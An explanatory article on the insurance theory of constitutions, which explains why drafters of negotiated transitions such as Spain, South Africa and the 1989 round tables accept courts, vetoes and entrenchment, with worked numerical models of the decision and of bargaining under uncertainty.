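# The insurance theory of constitutions and power-sharing in negotiated political transitions

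## Negotiated transitions and the limits their designers put on power

The insurance theory of constitutions is an account, from law and political science, of why politicians write rules that restrict governments they may soon lead. According to the theory, constitution drafters who don't know how strong they will be afterwards accept limits on power because those limits will protect them if they lose. Tom Ginsburg, an American legal scholar, named the idea in a 2002 article about constitutional courts. Other scholars have made similar arguments about electoral systems, vetoes and constitutional amendment rules.

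Parties that write a constitution together are usually about to run against each other in an election, and one of them will soon govern under the rules they wrote. That party will be constrained by any court that can annul its laws and any clause that only two-thirds of parliament can change. Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, describes a two-stage game in which the drafters choose institutions and then fight an election whose outcome depends partly on those institutions and partly on luck. The puzzle is why a party that might win the election would agree to limit the winner's power.

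Ginsburg doubts that drafters act for the citizens, who want protection from whoever rules. Citizens cannot easily organise to watch over the drafting, so drafters have room to serve themselves, and much of the evidence on constitution-making suggests that they do. Explaining why they limit power therefore requires identifying what they gain. In the insurance theory, they gain *political insurance*, a limit on government that drafters accept because it will protect them if they lose power. The *premium* is the freedom of action they give up if they win.

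### The main terms

A *negotiated transition* is a change of regime on terms agreed by outgoing rulers and their opponents, when neither side has defeated the other. Spain's move from dictatorship to democracy after 1975 is the standard example; Romania's violent revolution of 1989 does not qualify. *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation* (Mainwaring 1989) recommends the political scientists Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter's definition of "transition" as "the interval between one political regime and another". *Power Asymmetries and the Origins of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Corrales 2006) defines a *pact* broadly as any compromise that at least one governing force and one opposition force sign. Poland's Round Table agreement of April 1989 was a pact, and a whole constitution can be one too.

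*Power-sharing* covers rules that give several groups office, divide authority among them, or constrain whoever governs. After the fall of communism, for example, Czechs and Slovaks agreed to rotate the governorship of the central bank between their two republics every year.

*Judicial review* is the power of judges to strike down laws or government acts that breach the constitution. Hungary's new Constitutional Court used this power in 1990 to abolish the death penalty.

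*Proportional representation* gives parties seats roughly in proportion to their votes. Czechoslovakia used it for its first free election in 1990. Charvát, in *Teorie společenské volby a volební design 1989 až 1990*, attributes such choices in Central Europe to parties that could not predict their results and wanted to keep the worst possible one tolerable. Elster reports in *Constitutionalism in Eastern Europe* that Albania's main opposition party fought for proportional voting at first but accepted a majority system as its confidence grew. The Communists then won about two-thirds of the seats.

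A *minority veto* is a rule that lets a defined minority block some or all decisions. Czechoslovakia had a strong one. Constitutional changes needed three-fifths of the lower house and three-fifths of each half, Czech and Slovak, of the 150-member upper house, so 31 of the 75 members in either half could block a change. This veto came from the communist constitution of 1968, not from the bargaining of 1989, and it had never mattered while one party decided everything.

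*Entrenchment* means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law, usually by requiring a supermajority, which is well over half the votes. After the revisions of 1989 and 1990, Hungary's constitution required two-thirds of parliament for amendments and for ordinary laws in certain fields, including electoral law. A *sunset clause* expires on a set date unless renewed. For example, South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 promised the larger parties cabinet seats until 1999.

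These devices protect against different losses. A minority veto is worthless to a party with too few seats to use it, and proportional representation does little for a party with hardly any voters. A court can still hear a complaint from a party with no seats at all, if its rules of access allow. Ginsburg points out that a court with a few members also costs much less to run than a second chamber of parliament, and calls judicial review "cheap minoritarianism".

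### Spain, South Africa and the round tables

In Spain, reformers from Francisco Franco's dictatorship, led by the prime minister Adolfo Suárez, bargained with socialists, communists and regional nationalists from 1976 to 1978. The reformers feared reprisals and the break-up of the state, while the opposition feared the army, which Franco's officers still commanded. Di Palma (1990), in *To Craft Democracies*, uses the Spanish name for the result, *reforma pactada*, a negotiated agreement between democratic forces and interests from the old regime. He admits that it surprised the experts.

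South Africa's talks began in 1990, after the National Party government released Nelson Mandela and lifted its ban on the African National Congress (ANC). They ended with the constitution of 1996. The National Party drew most of its support from the white minority and feared what an unchecked majority might do to property, jobs and language rights. The ANC feared a permanent white veto, and an army and civil service that could sabotage an ANC government.

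The Eastern European round tables were talks between communist governments and their opponents, starting in Poland in February 1989 and spreading to Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria within about a year. The communists feared electoral ruin and retribution, while the opposition feared Soviet intervention, at least until the autumn of 1989. Elster records, for example, that the Solidarity adviser Bronisław Geremek rejected completely free elections in Poland as too radical for Moscow.

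The five round tables differed considerably. Elster compares them using a model with four actors: hardliners and reformers inside the regime, and moderates and radicals outside it. Reformers and moderates do the real negotiating, and each side uses its own extremists to frighten the other. Only Poland had all four. In Hungary the opposition did not divide clearly into moderates and radicals. In Bulgaria the hardliners had already gone, and the opposition had too little structure to divide. In Czechoslovakia and East Germany the opposition more or less dictated the terms and the old elite won no concessions, so neither country fits the definition of a negotiated transition very well.

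They are still useful cases because they show a gap in the insurance theory, which explains why a frightened party wants protection but not whether it gets it. That depends on what the party can still offer or threaten. The Czechoslovak communists had every reason to want protection in November 1989, but they got none because they had nothing left to trade for it. Corrales makes a related argument that governments accept restraints on themselves only under enough pressure from an opposition of comparable strength. Corrales also expects a government much weaker than its opponents, and so unsure of its electoral fate, to avoid making a pact at all, whereas a simple reading of the insurance theory would predict that such a government would be the most eager for protection.

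Demand for insurance also depends on what politicians believe about their prospects, and authoritarian rulers are poor judges of their own popularity. Mainwaring observes that many of them mistake the silence they have imposed for support, call elections they hope to win, and usually discover they were wrong. Poland's communists at least secured some protection through the pact, which guaranteed them and their allies 65 percent of the seats in the Sejm, the lower house (299 of 460). That left them eight short of the two-thirds they would need to override the new Senate. Elster thinks they no doubt expected to win those eight in the open contests, but they won none.

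### Where the theory came from

William Landes and Richard Posner took an early step in 1975, in *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective*. They treated a law as a deal between legislators and the interest groups that want it. The law is worth little to those groups if next year's majority can twist its meaning. If independent judges hold to the original bargain, the law stays valuable for longer, and legislators can get more for it today. Critics soon objected, in Ginsburg's summary, that a new legislature can repeal the old law instead of twisting it, and that it also controls the judges' salaries and budget.

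Przeworski, in *Democratization Revisited*, recalls that scholars of democratic transitions were "concerned first and foremost about stopping the killing", and that critics later attacked their readiness to compromise. Przeworski (1991), in *Transitions to democracy*, described the problem roughly as how to get to democracy when some people have the guns and others control the economy. Part of the answer depended on what the bargainers know about their own strength. Wikisum's *Przeworski*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, outlines three cases for a regime that has collapsed. If everyone knows that one side is stronger, the rules will favour that side. If everyone knows that the sides are equal, civil war may follow, and a makeshift democracy is often the way to avoid it. If nobody knows the balance of forces, the parties settle on extensive checks and balances, which is the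 most stable of the three outcomes.

Ramseyer (1994), in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts*, brought elections into the theory of courts. In Ginsburg's summary of the argument, politicians prefer independent judges when they expect elections to continue and expect to lose them. If either condition fails, they do better with judges they can manipulate.

Ginsburg extended Ramseyer's idea of the worried politician from ordinary politics to the drafting of a constitution. This weakens the objection to Landes and Posner, since a constitution is harder to amend than a statute is to repeal. Landes and Posner described *pre-commitment*, which means tying one's own hands so that others will trust one's promises. Ginsburg's drafters mainly want to bind a future government that they will not control, and they accept the same limits if they happen to win. Just as a merchant with insurance will sign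 contracts that would otherwise be too risky, a party that can appeal to a court may sign a constitution that it would otherwise have refused.

Ginsburg extended the argument in a 2003 book on the constitutional courts of Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia. The publisher's summary, in the American Bar Foundation's *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2009), presents judicial review as a solution to "the problem of uncertainty in constitutional design".

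### Why protections are adopted, and whether they last

Evidence about why drafters adopt protections is not evidence about whether those protections hold once power has shifted, though the two questions are easily confused.

Evidence about adoption comes from the time of drafting: how strong each party was, what it expected, and what it agreed to write. The 2002 article uses such evidence to test the theory, relating the design of constitutional courts in eighteen countries to the size of the largest party in each legislature. Its result could match the theory's prediction even if every one of those courts lost its powers five years later. Evidence about survival has to come from after adoption, ideally from a time when somebody had both the motive and the votes to get rid of the rule. A rule's survival also doesn't show why anyone adopted it. The Czechoslovak veto constrained the politicians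 of the early 1990s, but the communists who wrote it had hardly meant it as insurance against losing an election.

Politicians' motives for creating a constitutional protection can fade quickly. Italy's Christian Democrats supported a constitutional court while they were helping to write the postwar constitution, then delayed setting it up once they governed. The communists and socialists had opposed the court as an offence against popular sovereignty, but championed it once they were in opposition. Argentina's Peronists behaved similarly in the 1990s. *Judicial Reform in Argentina in the 1990s* (2004) traces how they wrote a stronger judiciary into the constitution but would not accept the constraints of an independent one, and how the president gave up control of the courts only when the party seemed likely to lose the 1999 election. Both episodes fit the insurance theory's account of what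 politicians want fairly well, but they also suggest that writing a protection into a constitution does not ensure that politicians will put it into practice.

Protections can also fail even when everyone obeys the rules. In 1989, Poland's communists and their smaller allied parties kept the 65 percent of lower-house seats they had been guaranteed, but the allied parties changed sides that summer, and by September a Solidarity adviser was prime minister.

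Any explanation of why drafters adopt protections has to consider whether they expect them to last, since a drafter who expects the winner to tear them up has no reason to make concessions for them. Ginsburg is fairly optimistic, because amending a constitution is difficult and manipulating a constitutional court is politically damaging. Przeworski was more pessimistic about rulers who negotiate their way out of power. According to Wikisum, the opposition's moderates can promise such rulers special guarantees, such as an army free of civilian control, but a democracy can later withdraw them if the consequences are not too serious. The army knows this, which raises the risk of an immediate coup.

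Ginsburg also makes a separate claim about survival. Democracy Paradox's *Tom Ginsburg*, a review of the 2003 book, quotes the view that judicial review "can ensure that minorities remain part of the system". Losers who can still win in court have less reason to leave it. This is plausible, but a comparison of drafting conditions cannot confirm it. Studies that follow constitutions over time come closer. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* reports that war and regime change endanger constitutions, and that features of their design and drafting process can extend their lives by decades. But a constitution's lifespan is only a rough guide to the fate of a particular clause, since politicians can gut a court without replacing the constitution.

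A harder problem is that the same circumstances may produce both a protection and its survival. Corrales argues that constitutions bring stability when the government is strong and the opposition not much weaker, because such an opposition can obtain terms it will accept. But rivals so evenly matched might also have kept each other in check with far fewer written protections. The survival of a protection in such a country therefore doesn't show how much it contributed to stability.

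## What it means to call a constitution insurance

In Ginsburg's two-stage game, drafters choose institutions before an election that none of them can be sure of winning. A drafter deciding whether to create a constitutional court therefore has to consider how the court would affect them both in government and in opposition.

### The rule for buying

Ginsburg reduces this decision to one inequality. Drafters will adopt judicial review if the probability of losing the election, multiplied by the average harm that losing would bring, exceeds the "agency costs" of review. Agency costs are what people lose by relying on someone else's judgement. Here they come from judges who may strike down laws that the drafters, once in government, want to pass. With *p* for the probability of losing, *H* for the harm and *C* for the cost of being constrained, the rule is:

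*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose a party puts the harm of losing to an unrestrained rival at 50 units and the burden of being constrained itself at 10. If it has a 40 percent chance of losing, its expected harm is 20, which exceeds the burden, so it should want the court. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected harm falls to 5 and it should decline. The break-even point is 20 percent, which is the burden divided by the harm.

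Changing the harm moves that point a long way, even if the cost stays at 10:

| Harm from losing | Break-even chance of losing | Decision at 10% | Decision at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | decline | decline |
| 50 | 20% | decline | adopt |
| 200 | 5% | adopt | adopt |

A party's reason to want a court depends as much on the size of its possible loss as on the probability of that loss, so a party with a 10 percent chance of losing 200 has as much reason to want one as a party with a 40 percent chance of losing 50.

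Ginsburg also expects drafters to want judicial review more, whatever their electoral prospects, if they think the judges will be loyal to them. Ran Hirschl's thesis of *hegemonic preservation* is that threatened elites move power to courts mainly because they expect the courts to stay friendly.

The rule is slightly rough because it assumes that a party gives up freedom of action whether it wins or loses. A householder pays for fire insurance whether or not the house burns down, but a party drafting a constitution before an election gives up freedom of action only if it wins. If 10 measures what a winner gives up, the party should compare *p* × 50 with (1 − *p*) × 10, and the break-even chance of losing falls from one in five to one in six. A party certain to lose gives up nothing for its protection. A party already in government is more like the householder, because the court constrains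 it from the start. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, for example, was still in power when President Ernesto Zedillo strengthened the judiciary in 1994, after seven decades in which judges had been subordinate. Finkel (2005) interprets the reform as a hedge by politicians who had lost control of some state and local results and were no longer sure of keeping the national government.

People who buy ordinary insurance are usually risk-averse, since the premium is normally higher than the average payout. Ginsburg illustrates risk aversion with a party that prefers a guaranteed year in government to a one-in-four chance of governing for four years, though both options average one year in office. The theory does not strictly need risk aversion, because the inequality compares plain averages and a court may spare the loser far more harm than it causes the winner. For example, freedom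 from arbitrary arrest is worth more to an opposition leader than the power to order that arrest is worth to most governments.

Risk aversion matters when the court takes from the winner exactly what it gives the loser. A party indifferent to risk would then want the court only if it expected to lose more than half the time, and two rivals can't both be right to expect that.

Ginsburg also calls strong judicial review a "minimax strategy", which limits the worst possible loss. Minimax differs from the inequality because it ignores the odds. A party following it would accept a harm of 10 to avoid a harm of 50 even if it had only a 1 percent chance of losing. The inequality fits the theory better because it explains why confident parties reject strong courts.

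### How bad it is to lose

Most later research used the competitiveness of elections to measure the demand for insurance. Epperly and Zeng (2024), in *The Demand for Insurance*, object that this omits how severe the consequences of losing office would be. They define demand as the probability of losing office multiplied by the severity of what follows, which politicians then weigh against the premium. People along the lower Mississippi buy flood insurance because floods there are both likely and expensive. A small loss isn't worth insuring even if it is almost certain, and few people insure against a catastrophe they think will never come.

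The consequences of losing office vary greatly between countries. By 1970, more than 60 percent of Venezuela's former leaders since the Second World War had been imprisoned, gone into exile or been killed by their successors after leaving office. The figure was 12.5 percent in Costa Rica and zero in India. A Venezuelan president with the same electoral prospects as an Indian prime minister therefore had a much stronger reason to want independent judges.

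Epperly and Zeng measure demand for insurance by multiplying a political competition score, from 0 to 1, by one plus the share of former leaders punished. A country that scores 0.4 for competition has a demand of 0.8 if it has punished all its former leaders and 0.4 if it has punished none. Without the added one, demand would be zero wherever no former leader had been punished, which would imply that losing was harmless. Adding one also means that punishing every former leader only doubles demand, so the measure probably understates how much severity matters in the worst places.

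The premium is harder to measure, and Epperly and Zeng treat it as constant while admitting that it isn't. They suggest that the theory's prediction could even reverse where politics is a clash of whole worldviews and people think the court has taken a side, because independent judges then look like part of the danger. In the inequality, the premium rises along with the harm. Suppose the harm of losing goes from 50 to 200, but the premium, here the burden of living under a hostile court, goes from 10 to 90. A party with a 40 percent chance of losing should now reject the court, since its expected harm is only 80.

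The severity of a possible loss also casts doubt on Ginsburg's remark that autocrats have no need for judicial review. Davis (2024), in *The “Case” for Independent Courts*, argues that authoritarian rulers become more willing to tolerate or create independent courts as their risk of losing office grows. This could hold even when the risk is small, since a ruler with a 2 percent chance of falling and 1,000 to lose has an expected harm of 20, the same as the worried party in the first example. But a court may not be able to help. Epperly and Zeng call law a weak shield against attacks from outside the law, and a court would do little for a ruler who expects a coup, because the new junta would ignore its rulings.

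### Power, policy and personal safety

Losing can cause several kinds of harm. In *The forms and limits of constitutions as political insurance*, Dixon and Ginsburg (2017) distinguish insurance for power, policy and personal safety.

Power insurance protects a party's position in political competition. Dramanda (2025), in *Refining Political Insurance*, traces Indonesia's Constitutional Court to one party's fear of losing the presidency. Megawati Soekarnoputri's party won the most seats in the 1999 election, 154 of 462, but a coalition of Islamic parties secured the presidency for Abdurrahman Wahid, whose own party had only 51. His opponents used two financial scandals among his associates against him, and in 2001 the national assembly removed him and installed Megawati. Her party worried that the same thing could happen to her, so it proposed a stricter procedure. The resulting constitutional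 amendment allowed the assembly to remove a president only for breaking the law and created a constitutional court to judge whether the president had done so.

Dramanda argues that this case requires a refinement of the theory, because the buyers were newly elected politicians and the standard account is about incumbents who are losing power. The refinement seems unnecessary, since the inequality does not depend on how long a party has been in power. A bigger difference is that the court made Megawati's removal less likely, whereas insurance normally reduces the damage from a loss without changing its likelihood. Much of what scholars call power insurance also works more by preventing losses than by limiting their damage.

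Policy insurance protects laws and rights that the next government might repeal. South Africa's National Party, for example, worried about property and language rights. A court that guarantees fair elections helps such a party only indirectly, because a permanent minority can compete freely and still lose every time. The party needs the particular right written into the constitution and judges willing to enforce it.

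Personal insurance protects former rulers from prison, exile or death. In *Dealing with Dictators*, Albertus and Menaldo (2014) found that outgoing dictators in transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004 were less likely to be severely punished if they had imposed a constitution that stayed in force afterwards. A dictator strong enough to do that may also have had loyal officers or rich allies to protect him. Albertus and Menaldo try to isolate the constitution's effect using instrumental variables, which are factors that influence the constitution but should not affect the dictator's fate in any other way. But their finding concerns whole constitutions, so it does not show that courts in particular kept anyone out of prison.

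### Insurance and pre-commitment

A party might also accept a court to make its promises believable, which is the pre-commitment explanation. Ginsburg separates the two theories by their predictions for cases where one party dominates the drafting. If pre-commitment is right, a larger dominant party should lead to a stronger court, because the smaller parties fear it will win the election and abuse its power, so they want more protection before they sign. The insurance theory predicts a weaker court instead, because a party that expects to govern wants few limits on its power.

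These predictions conflict only if the dominant party needs the others to sign. A dominant party pre-commits to get their consent, and one that can pass the constitution alone has no reason to do so. A weak court in a country with such a party fits the insurance theory but is little evidence against pre-commitment. A better test would be a case where one party is almost certain to win the election but can't adopt a constitution without its rivals.

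Both motives may operate at once. The party with a 10 percent chance of losing 50 gains 5 from the court as insurance but gives up 10 by accepting it. If its rivals refuse to sign without a court, and their signatures are worth another 8 to it, it should accept. An observer who saw only the finished constitution could easily conclude that insurance alone explained the court.

Ginsburg also prefers insurance because it explains why judicial review spread along with democracy. Elections make politicians unsure of keeping power, so they want protection. This argument is weaker than the one about dominant parties, because pre-commitment could explain the same trend. Governments in new democracies have no record of keeping their promises, so they have a particular need to make those promises credible.

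### Where the comparison with insurance breaks down

An insurance company does not usually cause the losses it covers. It collects premiums from many customers, pays the few who suffer a loss, and can be sued if it refuses. Under a constitution, the party that must honor the protection is also the party that threatens the harm, because judges have no troops and their rulings protect the losers only if the winners obey. Ginsburg accepts that the protection is imperfect and compares an ineffectual court to a bankrupt insurer. But an insurer's bankruptcy usually has little to do with any one customer's claim, whereas a government has most reason to defy judges over the measures that matter most to it, which are often the ones its opponents fear.

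A party should give up less for a court that the winner might defy. If the party has a 40 percent chance of losing 50, a court that always prevents the loss is worth 20 to it. If the winner would obey the court only half the time, the court is worth 10, which just equals what the party gives up by accepting it. A party that plans to ignore the court if it wins gives up nothing, so its rivals learn very little from its agreement to the constitution.

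The court may also help remove the protections that the theory expects it to guard. According to Verdugo (2019), Bolivia's 2009 constitution protected the political rights of likely election losers, but Evo Morales's government then eliminated those protections with the help of the Constitutional Court.

*Moral hazard*, the tendency of insured people to take less care, is easier to apply to constitutions. Ginsburg mentions that a party's members might work less hard in elections if judicial review made losing less painful. This effect is probably small, since a defeated party still loses office. The risk is more serious with personal insurance, because leaders who expect to escape punishment may abuse their power more freely. An independent court limits this risk because it can still convict a former leader on good evidence, whereas a blanket amnesty also protects the guilty.

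Buyers of insurance normally know what they are buying, but the Polish judge Lech Garlicki doubts that Poland's rulers did when they created a constitutional court. According to his chapter in Pasquino and Billi's *The Political Origins of Constitutional Courts* (2009), General Jaruzelski's military government added the court to the constitution in March 1982, three months after imposing martial law. The generals cared more about another new court, which could try former officials, and regarded the constitutional court as harmless decoration. As a precaution, parliament could reject its rulings on statutes by a two-thirds vote, and the Communist Party controlled more than 90 percent of the members. Conservatives in the regime saw the danger more clearly and delayed the law needed to establish the court until 1985. Garlicki attributes the court's rise to miscalculation, luck and the persistence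 of its judges. He thinks insurance is only part of the explanation, and perhaps not the most important part.

Pasquale Pasquino, who edited the volume with Francesca Billi, goes further and suspects that Ginsburg's hypothesis wrongly describes most cases, though it might still be useful as advice for people designing constitutions. Poland in 1982 is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because the generals had no free election to lose and the inequality would not have predicted a court.

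The Polish judges themselves did a good deal to make their court worth having. In their first judgment, in May 1986, they annulled a cabinet regulation. Officials criticised them sharply and demanded a rehearing, but the full court confirmed the decision by 11 votes to 1. Over the next three years the judges ruled against the government in almost all of about 25 cases, mostly on technical limits to ministers' powers, which won them enough support to help the court survive the end of communism. *Efficacious judging on apex courts* (2018) criticises insurance theory for leaving courts little role in their own destiny. Poland supports this criticism, because its judges made their court more reliable by choosing cases carefully, which an insurance policy cannot do for itself.

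The Polish court's founding law put the martial-law decrees outside its jurisdiction. Under communist rule, at least, its judges could restrain ministers but could offer little to people imprisoned under martial law. Epperly and Zeng, by contrast, find it hard to imagine judges who could protect an opposition's policies but not its leaders' personal safety.

### Parties that expect to alternate in power

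If there is only one election, the winner has no reason to obey the court afterward. *When the Devil Turns …* (Stephenson 2003) instead models risk-averse parties that compete for office repeatedly, with independent judges restraining whichever party governs. A government that overrides the judges gets its way now, but it can expect its rivals to do the same when they take over. In the model, support for independent judicial review lasts only if the political system is competitive enough, the judges' doctrine is moderate enough, and the parties are sufficiently risk-averse and concerned about the future.

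The numbers from the one-election example illustrate these conditions. Suppose that a governing party loses 10 each term by obeying the court, that a party in opposition loses 50 a term if there is no court, and that one act of defiance destroys the court permanently. A party that expects to spend 40 percent of future terms in opposition gains an average of 20 a term from having the court and loses an average of 6 by obeying it, for a net gain of 14. If it defies the court, it gains 10 now but loses an average of 14 in every later term. It should therefore obey if it values each term at least about 42 percent as much as the one before.

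If the party expects to be in opposition only 20 percent of the time, the net gain falls to 2 a term, and the party will obey the court only if it values each term at least 83 percent as much as the one before. At 10 percent, the court leaves the party worse off, and even a very patient party would get rid of it. Every party that might govern needs enough reason to obey, so a party that is nearly always in office can end the arrangement however much its rivals value it.

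Moderate doctrine matters because it limits what a party loses by obeying the judges. If they were so hostile to its programme that it lost 30 a term by obeying, a party with a 40 percent chance of opposition would again gain only 2 a term on average. It would then have to value each term at almost 94 percent of the one before for obedience to be worthwhile. Risk aversion makes obedience more attractive, because a risk-averse party gives the danger of unprotected opposition more weight than a simple average does.

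Bustos and Garoupa (2020), in *How Does Court Stability Affect Legal Stability?*, use a related model to show the value of moderation. Two coalitions of judges on a court, Blue and Red, want different legal rules. Blue has the majority now but may lose it. If Blue imposes its preferred rule, Red will impose its own as soon as it can, but if Blue leaves the existing rule alone, Red may do so too. Changing the rule has a fixed cost, and each coalition's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the rule and its ideal.

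In this example, Blue's ideal is 0, Red's is 1, making a change carries a penalty of 0.3, and both sides care about the next period as much as the present one. Red would leave a rule at 0.5 alone because changing it would gain Red only 0.25. Blue would replace that rule only if its chance of keeping the majority were above 80 percent. Blue would immediately replace a rule at 0.9, whatever its chance of keeping the majority, because the rule is so far from its ideal. A rule at 0.1 would last only until Red got a majority. Blue and Red are coalitions of judges choosing a rule, while Stephenson's parties are deciding whether to tolerate judges at all. The reasoning still helps explain why those parties need moderate courts, because if doctrine is close enough to one side's ideal, the other side will overturn it even at the risk of retaliation.

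## Kinds of uncertainty about future power

The parties in the examples so far knew their chance of losing, whether 10 percent or 40. Politicians in a real transition seldom know theirs so exactly, and scholars use "uncertainty" for at least four different situations.

Sometimes both sides think they may lose. In Spain in 1978, the governing centrists and the Socialists each had a realistic chance of winning the next election. Each could accept limits on its own future government in return for the same limits on its rival's. This mutual insurance is the only one of the four situations that the insurance theory accurately describes.

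A party may instead know that it will lose but still hold power worth trading, as South Africa's National Party did in the early 1990s. Przeworski argues in *Democracy as a contingent outcome of conflicts* (1988) that in a dictatorship somebody can always prevent outcomes that would badly damage their interests. Rulers who agree to a free election give up that ability and can ask for future protection in return. The other side does not expect to need the protection itself and agrees to it only because it wants the rulers to leave.

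A party can also confidently overestimate its future power, as Poland's communists did in 1989. Such a party is likely to ask for less protection than it needs, so the terms it accepts may reflect a bad forecast more than a considered choice.

Finally, the odds of winning power may be impossible to estimate. Benoit and Schiemann's *Institutional choice in new democracies* studies the bargaining over Hungary's 1989 electoral law and criticizes most theories of how institutions arise for assuming stable conditions rather than such acute uncertainty. Hungary had not held a free national election since the 1940s, so its parties had little on which to base a forecast.

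### A bargain between two parties

Suppose two parties, A and B, are about to fight an election or a war. The winner will take everything, worth 100, and the loser will get nothing. They could instead agree beforehand how to divide the 100, regardless of who turns out to be stronger. Each party values an amount *x* at the square root of *x*, so the whole prize is worth 10 to it and a quarter is worth 5. Both parties are therefore risk-averse, since each values a guaranteed quarter of the prize as much as an even chance of winning it all.

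If A's chance of winning is *p*, the contest is worth 10*p* to it on average. It will accept a share only if the square root of that share is at least 10*p*, so it needs at least 100*p*². B's chance is 1 − *p*, and it needs at least 100(1 − *p*)². Subtracting both minimums from 100 gives the width of the range of splits that both sides would accept:

100 − 100*p*² − 100(1 − *p*)² = 200*p*(1 − *p*)

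| A's chance of winning | Shares for A that both accept | Width of range | Would A accept 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 to 75 | 50 | yes |
| 60% | 36 to 84 | 48 | yes |
| 70% | 49 to 91 | 42 | yes |
| 80% | 64 to 96 | 32 | no |
| 90% | 81 to 99 | 18 | no |

A will reject an even split once its chance passes about 71 percent, because 100*p*² then exceeds 50. A stronger favourite can still make a deal, but the deal will mostly reflect its advantage. If A's chance is 90 percent, for example, B can get at most 19.

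The range depends on risk aversion. A risk-neutral party values *x* at *x*, so A needs at least 100*p* and B at least 100(1 − *p*). Those minimums add up to 100, so the only split both would accept gives each party what it would have received from the contest on average, and neither gains by agreeing.

The range reopens if conflict destroys value. If a fight would destroy 20 of the 100, risk-neutral parties need only 80*p* and 80(1 − *p*), so the range is 20 wide whatever the odds. Such parties have good reason to settle when the alternative is civil war, but much less when it is an election, unless the winner would harm the loser more than it benefited itself.

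A sale of power doesn't require uncertainty. Suppose the old rulers are certain to lose a free election but can refuse to hold one, and there are 100 units of value to divide. If they kept power by force, they would get 30 and their opponents 10, while strikes, sanctions and violence would destroy the other 60. Both sides would be better off with any split that gave the old rulers between 30 and 90. But once the rulers have given up power, they can no longer get 30 by force, so their opponents have less reason to keep their side of the deal. Przeworski saw the same problem in guarantees for an outgoing army. Parties that expect to alternate in office are less exposed to it.

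Overconfidence can shrink or eliminate the range of splits that both sides would accept. A government that believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, when its true chance is 40 percent, will insist on at least 64, though it would settle for 16 if it knew the truth. If its rivals correctly put their own chance at 60 percent, they need at least 36, which leaves exactly one split acceptable to both. If two parties each put their chances at 75 percent, each would need about 56, and no split could satisfy both.

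When nobody can state the odds, there is no value of *p* to put into the formula. The economist John Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) describes two schools of thought about how to choose rationally in this situation. One favours *maximin*, which, like Ginsburg's minimax strategy, considers only the worst possible outcome. The other, to which Harsanyi belonged, treats every position as equally likely. Under maximin, A and B would each accept any share above zero, since losing the contest would leave them with nothing. If they treated the odds as even, the shares for A that both would accept would range from 25 to 75. Maximin therefore makes agreement much easier, but it does little to help the parties choose among possible agreements.

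Some drafters have reasoned roughly this way. Vermeule's *Precautionary Constitutionalism* collects examples from the American debates over the Constitution of 1787. An opponent who wrote as "Brutus" held that the people should never authorise their rulers to do anything that would injure them, a rule that ignores how likely the injury is. Henry Lee complained that the opposition "objected to possibilities with no consideration of probabilities". But a drafter who followed Brutus's rule consistently would refuse almost every power of government, so probably few have done so.

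### The veil of uncertainty and the veil of ignorance

Scholars often describe uncertain drafters as choosing behind a veil, a metaphor that has two versions. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock introduced what later became known as the *veil of uncertainty* in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In its chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, people know their own interests but cannot predict whether they will win or lose future votes. Behind the philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, the people choosing principles of justice do not even know who they are.

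*Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule 2001) distinguishes a real drafter's uncertainty from that of Rawls's chooser, who knows how a decision will affect each citizen but not which citizen she will be. A real drafter usually knows who she is but may not know who will gain more from the decision. An official who puts her shares in a blind trust has the drafter's kind of uncertainty, because she knows she is an investor but not which decisions would make her richer.

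In the bargaining example, nobody behind Rawls's veil would know whether they belonged to A or B, so they would have nothing to haggle over. Someone following maximin would choose an even split because it makes the smaller share as large as possible. Harsanyi's assumption of equal odds leads to the same choice, given the square-root values. Behind Buchanan and Tullock's veil, a party with a 60 percent chance of winning still knows that it is the favourite and holds out for at least 36.

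Buchanan and Tullock's chooser picks the voting rule that minimizes the sum of the expected harm from collective decisions and the burden of bargaining. When few people have to agree, others will often impose decisions that harm him. Requiring more people to agree makes bargaining take longer, and near unanimity a few holdouts can demand enormous concessions. Let *s* be the share of votes a decision needs, and suppose that the expected harm is 100(1 − *s*)² and the bargaining burden is 50*s*². The total is lowest when *s* is two-thirds. If the harm doubles, the best rule rises to four-fifths. Buchanan and Tullock therefore find nothing special about a bare majority, and they expect people to want stricter rules for decisions that could take away property or personal rights.

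General rules thicken this veil because their effects on particular people are harder to trace. In *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan (1985) give the example of a dairy farmer who would oppose a cut in milk subsidies but might support a ban on all political interference with prices. The cut would certainly cost him money, but the ban would also end the support for other producers that he pays for, so he can't easily tell whether it would leave him better off.

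Long-lasting rules have a similar effect. Suppose a party cares equally about each term and has an 80 percent chance of winning the next election, but its lead over even odds halves with each election, so its chance falls to 65 percent and then to 57.5 percent. It would refuse an even split that lasted one term. Over two terms its average chance is 72.5 percent, which is still slightly too high for it to accept. Over three terms the average is 67.5 percent, and it would accept.

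This works only if the party expects the rule to last and its lead to fade. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast 2012) estimates that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of just sixteen years, or about four elections in many countries. And a party that represents a permanent ethnic majority may be as sure of winning the fifth election as the first. Buchanan and Tullock accept this limit, writing that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into groups that form predictable coalitions, if one coalition has a clear advantage when the constitution is written. South Africa was close to such a society, so its bargain is better described as a sale than as a choice made behind a veil of uncertainty.

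Buchanan's defenders stress that the uncertainty behind his veil is real rather than imagined. Econlib cites his standard example of liability for accidents, where hardly anyone knows whether they will cause an accident or suffer one. The economist Bryan Caplan replies, in *Magna Carta Club*, that most constitutional rules lock in existing political advantages. Buchanan and Tullock would answer that everyone must agree to the rules, so nobody can write them for one group's benefit. But they assume this unanimity, and few real constitutions have required it. The assumption also makes it hard to tell how much the veil contributes, since a right to refuse would protect weak parties even if they could predict every future vote.

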